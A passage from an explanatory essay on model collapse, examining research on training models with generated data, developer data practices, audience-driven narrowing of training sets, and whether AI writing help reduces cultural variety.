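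*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that people have misread some earlier results, which show that keeping a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse, not that it is necessary. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) supports this by proving that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the real share falls towards zero. But the same paper also constructs artificial cases in which models collapse very quickly even though all the data is kept.

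### What developers do

In real pretraining, new data is added to old data more than it replaces it. Web archives hold so much old text that some models matched a version of Wikipedia years older than their training cutoff. The new work people keep publishing is another safeguard. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* cites research in which regularly adding real data prevented collapse.

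But developers can't train on everything. If a company has the computing power to train on ten trillion tokens and uses two trillion of them for generated text, that text displaces other material, as in *Strong Model Collapse*. Post-training can come even closer to replacement. The Think version of OLMo 3, for example, lost much of its variety while imitating millions of answers from just two other models. Filtering out generated content is one remedy, but it works only if developers can recognise it.

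Developers also choose data for quality and appeal, whereas the simple theory assumes a random sample. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of dragon and rabbit stories, but people share the dragon stories twice as often, and only shared stories enter the next training set. If each set replaces the last, dragon stories will make up 97% of the set after five rounds. If the developer keeps all the earlier data and each round adds the same amount, the figure will be 72%. Keeping old data slows this kind of narrowing but doesn't stop it, because audience preference causes it, not chance. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves the effect of human filtering to future research.

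### From similarity scores to culture

The News Minute's *AI-induced cultural stagnation is no longer speculation* draws a much broader conclusion from Hintze and colleagues' picture loops, claiming that stagnation is already happening. The loops ran between two models, with no audience, editor or artist to reject repetitive images, so they are a poor description of how a magazine or film gets made.

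In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett describes an opinion paper in which computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California argue that chatbots could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt. This is plausible if people stop considering unusual solutions, but a rise in textual similarity doesn't establish it. A similarity score can rise because writers no longer mention the goddess when they describe Diwali, or because they have all learned the usual way to ask for time off. The first is a much greater cultural loss.

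Human cultures also converge without AI. Hintze and colleagues mention flood stories in more than 500 cultures, and spirals and zigzags in prehistoric art from places with no known contact. Shared forms leave plenty of room for difference, and too much sameness can create a demand for something else. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the model's suggestions often led people to describe biryani as rich and aromatic, while an unaided writer mentioned nutmeg and date chutney. Such details would stand out if other food writers all used the same adjectives.

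Audiences and editors don't always reward that writer, and they can add to the sameness by choosing more of what sold last year. The before-and-after studies of published work reflect some of these choices, and they still found a small loss of variety.

Selection can also hide a loss of variety. If an editor prints 12 of 500 submissions, and AI help reduces the number of different plots among those submissions from 300 to 60, the magazine could look as varied as before. But one of the 240 lost plots might have produced the year's best story, and readers couldn't tell that it was missing.
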